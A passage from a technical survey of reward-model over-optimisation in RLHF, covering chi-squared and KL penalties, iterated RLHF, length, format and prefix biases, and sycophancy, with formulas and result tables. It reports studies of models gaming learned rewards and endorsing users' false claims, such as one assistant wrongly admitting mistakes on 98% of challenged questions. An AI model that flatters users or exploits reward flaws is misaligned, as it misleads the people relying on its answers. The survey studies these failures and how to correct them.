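where $\theta_k$ is how strongly the response shows feature $k$ and $\Phi_k$ is how much that feature counts across all responses. Neither can be negative. The network estimates a distribution for each of them instead of a single value, and training favours distributions close to zero unless the comparisons give a reason to move. This should filter out features that fit only a few comparisons by accident.

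With 40,000 training comparisons and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, this method predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. In a best-of-n test, the ordinary model's choices got worse by the gold standard as optimisation increased, while the Bayesian model's did not. The Bayesian model's scores also depended less on length, although in principle the filter could miss a bias present in most of the comparisons.

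### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

A different approach leaves the reward model alone and changes the penalty for drifting. The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of how much likelier a response has become, so making a response 1,000 times as likely costs only 1.5 times as much per use as making it 100 times as likely. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for the chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself:

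$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

With this penalty, each sample of a response that training has made 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy is penalised about ten times as heavily as one made 100 times as likely. This ratio of probabilities is a reasonable measure of how little the comparison data shows about a response, because responses that the reference policy rarely produces will rarely appear in comparisons drawn from it.

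The difference is large in the earlier example with three responses, where the reward model gave the harmful response C a 3 and the good answer A a 1. Under a KL penalty, a response's ideal probability grows exponentially with its score. Under a chi-squared penalty, it grows only linearly:

$$\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{r(y)-c}{2\beta}\right)$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

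| Penalty | $\beta$ | A (good) | B (useless) | C (harmful, overrated) | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.5 | 0.847 | 0.076 | 0.077 | 0.69 |
| KL | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.002 | 0.831 | −1.49 |
| KL | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | −2.00 |
| Chi-squared | 0.5 | 0.838 | 0.158 | 0.003 | 0.83 |
| Chi-squared | 0.25 | 0.994 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.98 |
| Chi-squared | 0.02 | 0.948 | 0.000 | 0.052 | 0.85 |

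The two coefficients aren't directly comparable, but the best result at any coefficient is 0.79 with KL and 0.99 with chi-squared. Over-optimisation is still possible with the chi-squared penalty, and the policy gives only C once $\beta$ falls to 0.001. The penalty also makes the policy less likely to give rare responses that deserve their scores. If C really were worth 3, the policy with $\beta=0.25$ would still give it less than 1% of the time.

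Huang, Zhan and colleagues turn this into a variant of DPO. DPO scores a response by $\beta\ln z$, where $z$ is the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The variant uses $\beta(\ln z+z)$ instead. They prove that the number of comparisons it needs to match any given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. With KL-based methods, the number can depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could learn. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and they also show that no method can offer the same guarantee for preferences in general.

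*Correlated Proxies* (2024) extends the idea to tasks with many steps, where a small change in each action can lead an agent into very different situations. It penalises the chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions that the trained policy and the reference policy encounter, using a separate network to estimate it. The paper proves that optimising a proxy with this penalty can improve the true reward. In several test environments designed to elicit reward hacking, policies trained this way earned more true reward than policies penalised on their actions alone. For InstructGPT, including situations in the penalty would make little difference if each whole response counts as one action, because a response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The relevant change would be from KL to chi-squared.

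Robust optimisation instead assumes that the scores may be wrong by up to some total amount $\delta$. The standard version maximises the worst-case reward, which can be too pessimistic. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy for whichever scores turn out to be right.

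Suppose that A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.9, and that the scores for this prompt could be wrong by a total of 0.5. The standard version splits the probability evenly, ignoring the fact that A scored higher. Minimising regret gives A a probability of

$$\frac12+\frac{1.0-0.9}{2\times0.5}=0.6$$

so the policy still leans towards A but allows for a mistake. With the same scores, InstructGPT's KL coefficient gave A 99.3%.

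During training, the method adds a bonus for responses that score well but that the policy seldom gives. The gold reward peaked at 1.43 with this method, compared with 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO. The standard robust version never got above 0.79, so too much caution was worse than none. A developer without a gold reward would still have to work out when to stop training to get these peak values.

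### Collecting new comparisons

Iterated RLHF collects comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrains the reward model on them and optimises the policy again. Unlike the methods above, it gives the reward model new information about the responses it misjudges. InstructGPT's developers did little of this iteration.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, where distance is again the square root of the KL divergence, the total gold reward is

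$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)+\beta d\ln k$$

The last term is the gain from splitting the training into rounds. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a single round peaks at a distance of 2.72 with a gold reward of 1.36. Covering the same distance in four rounds adds $0.5\times2.72\times\ln4\approx1.88$, for a total of 3.24. The formula also implies that four rounds, each covering a distance of 2.72, would reach four times the peak reward of one. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail if rounds were too short. The gain does not change $\alpha$, so new rounds would not remove the loss from random errors in the scores.

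*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reported less favourable results. Its experiments ran for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The proxy and gold rewards moved closer together, but for most versions of the method the improvement was small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Beyond about 200 nats, gold rewards were negative for the first round's policies but stayed positive for the fourth round's.

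Results depended heavily on what was carried over between rounds. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because the last reward model then had four times as much data as the first. Training only on the newest comparisons also gave clearly better results than the first round, so having newer data must have helped as well. Averaging the scores or the parameters of reward models from successive rounds did no better overall than using the latest model. With larger reward models, however, the ensembles that averaged scores nearly matched pooling by the fourth round.

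Restarting each round from the supervised policy was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering from earlier over-optimisation, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula describes continuing from the previous round, with each round adding distance to the last, but this was not a fair test of it because each round ran for 6,000 PPO steps, long enough to over-optimise, instead of stopping after a short distance. In practice, new comparisons can repair a reward model more easily than they can repair an over-optimised policy.

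### Updating the reward model from the policy's internal states

Collecting human comparisons after every policy update would be far too slow, so *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, R2M, for keeping the reward model up to date without new labels. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the policy's last layer computes as it processes a prompt and response. An attention module selects relevant information from these states and mixes it into the reward model's representation, giving it more weight as training goes on. After each policy update, R2M retrains this module and the final scoring layer and leaves the rest of the reward model frozen.

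R2M builds its training pairs from the reward model's own scores. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. A second loss term widens the gaps between scores, which tend to shrink as the policy's responses become more alike.

Huang, Xia and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with RLOO and measured how often a language-model judge preferred its answers to a reference model's, after a correction for length:

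| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.9% |
| Ordinary RLOO | 28.4% |
| RLOO, retraining only the scoring layer | 31.0% |
| RLOO with R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |

Nearly half of R2M's improvement over ordinary RLOO could be achieved without the hidden states, but the noise test suggests that the states also carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

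These results are surprising because R2M learns from its own labels. If the reward model overrates a response enough to rank it first, R2M labels that response the winner and reinforces the mistake. The policy also moved further from its starting point than under ordinary RLOO. It still won more comparisons, but final win rates don't show whether performance would decline with longer training.

### Forecasting the effect of an edit

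Developers often correct flaws in a reward model, but they normally learn what a correction does only after another training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* that they can predict much of the effect before that run.

A small step of reinforcement learning multiplies each response's probability by roughly $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The average amount of any feature $f$, such as the number of headings, then changes by about $\eta$ times the covariance of $f$ with the reward. An edit that changes the reward by $\Delta r$ should therefore change the feature by

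$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f]\approx\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)\big]$$

where $\kappa$ grows with the length of training at first. To calculate the covariance, a developer samples about 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and scores them with the old and new reward models. Suppose that four responses contain 0, 4, 8 and 12 list items, and the edit changes their scores by −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The covariance is 1.1, so the policy should start to write more list items.

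The team made eight edited reward models and an unedited control, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with each from six starting points, for 54 runs in all. They fixed their forecasts in advance. Two edits made the responses grow uncontrollably long, and the team excluded them under a rule set beforehand. For the other six, the forecasts gave the correct direction of change in all 20 cases where they agreed across starting points, and explained 82% of the changes in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. When the team replaced the original reward model with three better-trained ones, the same method explained 66%.

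A more obvious method is to delete a feature from a response and measure how much its score drops. This explained only 50% of the changes, and 7% for length. An edit that raised the reward for headings also raised the scores of the longer responses that contained them, which the deletion test did not detect.

Predicting whether an edit would reduce over-optimisation was harder. The forecast ranking of the six edits closely matched their measured effects on the gap between proxy and gold reward after 20 to 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77, so the edits that looked best early on tended to look worst later. A short trial run would have been just as misleading. The ranking of the three better-trained reward models did not reverse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend recalculating the covariance during training because the policy's responses,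 and thus the incentives, change.

### Who judged the improvements

A method can look successful because its gold standard shares the proxy's blind spots, so it matters who or what judged the result:

| Study | Judge of the trained policy or chosen responses |
|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, ensembles | A larger reward model, which also labelled the training data |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles | A larger reward model trained on the same data, and a language model |
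| Duan and colleagues, Bayesian reward model | A gold reward model, GPT-4.1 and two human experts |
| *Correlated Proxies*, chi-squared penalty | The test environments' true reward |
| Wang, Liu and Blanchet, worst-case regret | A gold reward model |
| Wolf and colleagues, iterated RLHF | A larger reward model, which also labelled the training data |
| Huang, Xia and colleagues, R2M | Language models |
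| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, forecasts | The average of two stronger reward models |

Only the Bayesian reward model was tested with human judges. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the policy trained with it and the same Llama model before this training, without knowing which model wrote which answer. On average, they preferred the trained policy in 51% of cases, the earlier model in 31%, and neither in 18%, though one expert's verdicts were much closer, at 52% to 42%. The test supports the claim that the training improved the answers, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian method caused the improvement, because it didn't include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

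## Length, format and other features that reward models overvalue

Ensembles of reward models do little to correct an error that all their members learn from the same comparisons. One such error is preference-model bias, in which a reward model systematically overvalues some feature of a response, such as its length.

The bias can arise in three ways. Labellers may like the feature, in which case the reward model reflects their preferences accurately, even if their quick judgements don't match what users need. Labellers may instead be indifferent to the feature but like something that tends to occur with it, as detail does with length, and the reward model learns to reward the wrong one. Or the pretrained network may have been biased towards the feature before it was trained on any comparisons.

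Researchers can often tell whether a reward model favors a feature because people like it or because of the pretrained network the model was built on. To test whether people like the feature, they can ask people to choose between two responses that differ only in that feature. To test the network's influence, they can train reward models built on different pretrained networks on the same comparisons. If those models disagree, the networks are probably responsible.

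### How much of the improvement is length

Length explained part of the success of Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that length can explain nearly all of a policy's gain in reward. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on three public datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to open questions. In Stack, upvotes on technical forums determined which answer was preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses and was told to make one of them unhelpful.

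The team grouped responses by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much PPO raised the reward within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length, so about 98% of the gain came from longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
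| Win rate of PPO against the SFT model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when length was the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longer response won in the training data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward-model score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The fourth row comes from an experiment without a reward model. The policy's reward depended only on how close its response came to a target length $L$:

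$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The target length for WebGPT is 156 tokens, so a 78-token response receives a reward of 0.5 and a 156-token response receives the maximum of 1. Policies trained with this length-based reward won about as often as those trained with the learned reward.

Language models imitating human annotators judged these contests, and they may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave answers of 141 tokens that won only 48% of the time, while the length-trained policy won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. Without the KL penalty, the length-trained policy's win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by describing more. The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward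 added little, but not that people want only length.

### From a slight skew to a large one

WebGPT's labellers chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated closely with length. To find out why, researchers tracked the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses during training. For most comparisons the gap stayed near zero, which suggests that the model learned little from them. The labellers had usually preferred the longer response in the comparisons the model predicted confidently and correctly, and the shorter one in those it got confidently wrong. Length was an easy pattern to learn, so a small number of easy examples may have had an outsized effect on the scores.

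Optimisation then increases the skew further, because a weak KL penalty magnifies small differences in score. Suppose two answers differ only in length and start out equally likely, and a reward model reproduces the 55.7% exactly. With the KL coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the ideal policy would give the longer answer 99.7% of the time.

### Lists, bold text, jargon and vagueness

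Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses that contained a format, removed it and left the content alone. An unbiased judge should score the formatted version higher about half the time. These are the actual percentages, with ties counting as half a win:

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
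| FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| OffsetBias, FsfairX after training against other biases | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |

Training meant to reduce a reward model's biases can also strengthen some of them. OffsetBias, which its developers trained for this purpose, favours lists more than the model it came from.

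People share some of these preferences, but less strongly. In a large set of conversations judged by users, the preferred responses were on average 20% longer than the others, compared with 36% longer in a set judged by GPT-4. People also tended to choose responses with bold text and lists, but they didn't share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links.

A small amount of data can give a reward model a format bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison with lists or bold text from a training set, and the resulting reward model was almost neutral about lists, preferring them 51% of the time. They then added pairs that were identical except that the winner had a list. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. Adding the same share of pairs for bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. So small a share was enough because only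 the format distinguished the winner from the loser. Policies trained with PPO or repeated rounds of DPO then used the favoured formats more than those trained with a single round of DPO.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o write pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the team checked how often four reward models disagreed with the majority.

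The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People chose it about as often, and disagreed with the models on only about 13% of these pairs. The preference for lists therefore seems to come from people. In the training data, when only one of the two responses had a list, labellers chose that response 65.5% of the time.

On the pairs testing jargon and vagueness, unlike those for the other features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time, so random choices would have matched people better. Labellers in the training data had chosen the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none, so training seems to have enlarged another slight skew. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. However, the rewritten responses exaggerate each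 feature, so ordinary answers may produce less disagreement.

### Position and irrelevant sentences

Some biases concern features unrelated to an answer's quality, such as its position among multiple-choice options. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model and four recent ones on multiple-choice questions, moving the correct answer between positions A and D. On school maths, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 7.6 to 27.7 points. For most of the models, it was much smaller on general knowledge. When the options appeared in a sentence instead, the older model favoured the last one and the newer models usually favoured the first.

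Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put short statements of identity in front of otherwise identical responses. They trained a Llama 2 reward model on answers from Reddit's legal-advice forum, using upvotes to determine which answers were preferred. The model scored a response beginning "I am a woman." above the same response without that sentence 98.8% of the time, and above the same response beginning "I am a man." about 90% of the time. When the researchers added "I am a woman." to the worse of two answers, the model's accuracy fell by 18 points.

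These biases came mostly from the comparison data. The pretrained models had different preferences among the prefixes, but after training on the Reddit data their preferences were similar. When trained on a dataset of machine-written responses, the reward models gave the highest scores to responses with no prefix. Assistants don't normally begin answers with these prefixes, so the test is weak evidence of how a deployed system would treat women or men. It does show that a few irrelevant words can affect the score more than the content of an answer.

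### Values from the pretrained network

In other cases the pretrained network matters more. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. For Llama, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned achievement.

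The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to these words. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but that still didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a third family of models.

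Kumar and colleagues found that the data mattered most. Christian and colleagues found that the starting network's influence persisted, probably because ordinary comparisons rarely bear on whether freedom is better than love. The KL penalty can't be relied on to remove that influence. In InstructGPT, both the reward model and the reference policy descended from GPT-3, so a leaning in GPT-3 could enter through the reward as well as the penalty. But the experiments covered only very short answers and did not train policies to see how much the leaning affects what they write.

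### Correcting the training

The most direct correction is to penalise length during reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues tried this, and also tried tripling the KL coefficient and leaving long responses out of the updates. These changes often made responses shorter than ordinary PPO's, though still longer than the SFT model's, and always lowered the reward. On two of the three datasets, the length penalty kept PPO from raising the reward at all.

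Changing the comparisons worked better in some cases. The team discarded examples until, at each difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, scores still correlated with length at 0.62 after balancing.

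Deleting data can also remove useful information. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with bold text or lists, they lost 57% of their comparisons and the reward model became less accurate. A reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, worked better. Training penalises correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting, and pushes the format score to account for the formatting instead. This reduced the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy was close to the original reward model's or better.

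A third approach adds counterfactual pairs to the training data to teach the reward model that a feature doesn't make a response better. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the losing response to include it, and kept the other response as the winner. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' preferences differed from people's on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%, and their benchmark accuracy hardly changed. The disagreement rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the models' preference for lists had already matched people's and the new pairs weakened it. Kumar and colleagues similarly reduced prefix bias by adding random prefixes to both responses without changing the label. Training on prefixes about race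 also reduced the effect of prefixes about gender.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Developers can also correct a reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues recorded the network's last internal representation, $h$, for wordy and concise versions of the same correct answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ associated with wordiness. They then removed that direction from every new response:

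$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha=1$, the correction removes the entire component of $h$ along $p$. If the last layer is linear with weights $w$, the score changes by $-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$, so the correction subtracts exactly what this direction contributed to the score. It also removes useful information if quality lies along the same direction. This is probably why the method failed for agreement with the user, where reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones.

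For length, it worked in both directions. The table shows how often two of the reward models scored a correct maths solution above an incorrect one:

| Reward model | Concise solution | Wordy solution | Wordy solution, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B (recent) | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model rewarded wordiness so much that it looked accurate on long solutions, but it did no better than chance on short ones. The recent model penalised wordiness, as did the other new models, whose developers had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers. All five models also gave hedged answers lower scores. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and removing the corresponding direction almost eliminated this loss. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only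 from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, went further into the network. They found the neurons whose activity best tracked length, paragraph breaks, repeated words from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When scoring a response, they fixed these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. They compared this with two simpler corrections, a fixed penalty per character and a regression that estimates how much of the score is due to length and subtracts it. The results below are FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench:

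| Correction | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| Regression on length | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| Fixed neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids a trade-off between the two kinds of pairs. For this reward model, it does so largely by changing very little. The simpler corrections gained more overall, but they can overcorrect. On another benchmark, the regression replaced a bias towards fancier style with a bias against it, raising accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% where the worse response had the fancier style and lowering it from 88.4% to 59.6% where the better one did.

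### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Correcting for one feature can also move the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a strong reward model, subtracting $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran four random seeds for each value of $\lambda$ (0, 4 and 8).

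| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

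Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to optimisation pressure shifting from length to confidence. This is plausible because Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model, among others, gives hedged answers lower scores, and caveats add length. But confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. The policy may have got more answers wrong because it wrote less, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

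A simplified case shows how such a shift can occur. Suppose that a reward model adds up length, confidence and correctness, and that only correctness matters to users. If the three follow a joint normal distribution under the reference policy, the ideal policy moves each average by that feature's covariance with the reward, divided by the KL coefficient $\beta$. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the other two averages by

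$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence})}{\beta}\qquad\Delta_{\text{correctness}}=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{correctness})}{\beta}$$

If the covariances are −0.3 and 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, confidence rises by 0.6 and correctness falls by 0.4. The reward for length had been lowering confidence and raising correctness, and the correction removed both effects.

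These covariances are defined over the policy's own responses, whereas reward-model benchmarks usually contain other models' responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can succeed with one reference policy and do harm with another while every score on a fixed benchmark stays the same. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward.

They found a related problem when they retested the regression on length with five reward models. Across all prompts together, the regression cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy chooses among responses to a single prompt. Among responses to the same general request, the four newer reward models gave longer responses lower scores after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

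A survey of 30 published studies of reward-model corrections found that none reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias. It recommends optimising against the corrected reward model from at least two different starting policies, even if only with best-of-n sampling, and measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as correctness. A bias could still move to an unmeasured feature.

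## Sycophancy: when agreement is rewarded as quality

Agreement with the user is harder to correct for than length or bold text, because users are often right. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. It differs from politeness, since a model can correct a mistake courteously, and from justified agreement, where the user is right or has given a good reason to reconsider. It also differs from ignorance, where the model would have given anyone the same wrong answer. InstructGPT's theories about why people should eat socks after meditating are sycophantic only if the model would have rejected the idea when asked about it neutrally.

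Researchers therefore usually ask a model the same question with and without the user's view and compare the answers. Some use a broader definition of sycophancy. ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, covers requests for personal advice. It counts responses as sycophantic if they validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's premise, even when no factual claim is involved.

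### What people and reward models prefer

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published the first evidence in 2022. In their multiple-choice tests, a user described their background and beliefs, then asked which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supported. Larger models were more likely to pick the user's position. Later papers differ on RLHF's effect in this experiment. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that RLHF increased sycophancy in models with up to 52 billion parameters. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, report that large pretrained models already agreed with users and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it.

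Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five commercial and open assistants on more natural requests. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed it as that poet's work, although they could identify the right one. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

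*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested whether human feedback encourages sycophancy by having GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. A logistic regression on these features predicted labellers' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Labellers also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, so the preference for agreement was modest.

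Sharma and colleagues then used 266 common misconceptions to directly compare how sycophantic and truthful replies are rated. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

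These tests are demanding because the team told a model to write deceptive replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Ordinary sycophantic answers would be less convincing. The 95% figure may also be partly due to how little a one-line correction offers. On the other hand, the crowd workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had less reason than a real user to like the replies that agreed with them.

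Newer reward models still make this mistake. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt:

| Reward model | Endorsed the user's wrong answer | Endorsed the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
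| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Ignorance doesn't explain the errors, because the questions were selected so that each model had picked the right answer before the user suggested one. But not all of the errors come from agreeing with the user. DeBERTa also became less accurate when the user suggested the right answer, so any suggestion seems to disturb its scores.

### When optimisation increases agreement

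A reward model that sometimes prefers agreement does not necessarily produce a more sycophantic policy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-n sampling, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often as n grew. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out what determines whether sycophancy increases or decreases.

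They start from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward. They write the exponent as $t\,r$, where the tilt $t$ is the inverse of InstructGPT's coefficient, so a higher tilt means stronger optimisation. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Under the ideal policy, the probability of agreement is

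$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[A\,e^{t r}\big]}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{t r}\big]$$

Subtracting the original probability, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]$, leaves

$$\text{change in agreement}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A\,e^{t r}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{t r}]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\,e^{t r}\big)}{Z}$$

If $p$ is the reference policy's probability of agreeing with a false claim, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{tr}$ over its agreeing and correcting responses, optimisation changes the probability of agreement by $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)/Z$. The numerator is the covariance between agreement and $e^{tr}$ under the reference policy. Since $Z$ is positive, optimisation increases agreement exactly when this covariance is positive.

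Suppose that the reference policy agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and that the reward model gives every agreeing response 1 and every correction 0.5. This gap means labellers would choose agreement 62% of the time. At a tilt of 1, the weights are $e^{1}\approx2.72$ and $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$, so agreement rises to

$$\frac{0.3\times2.72}{0.3\times2.72+0.7\times1.65}\approx41\%$$

The table shows what happens at higher tilts, and for a reference policy that agrees only 1% of the time:

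| Tilt | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 2% |
| 4 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |
| 50 (InstructGPT's coefficient) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

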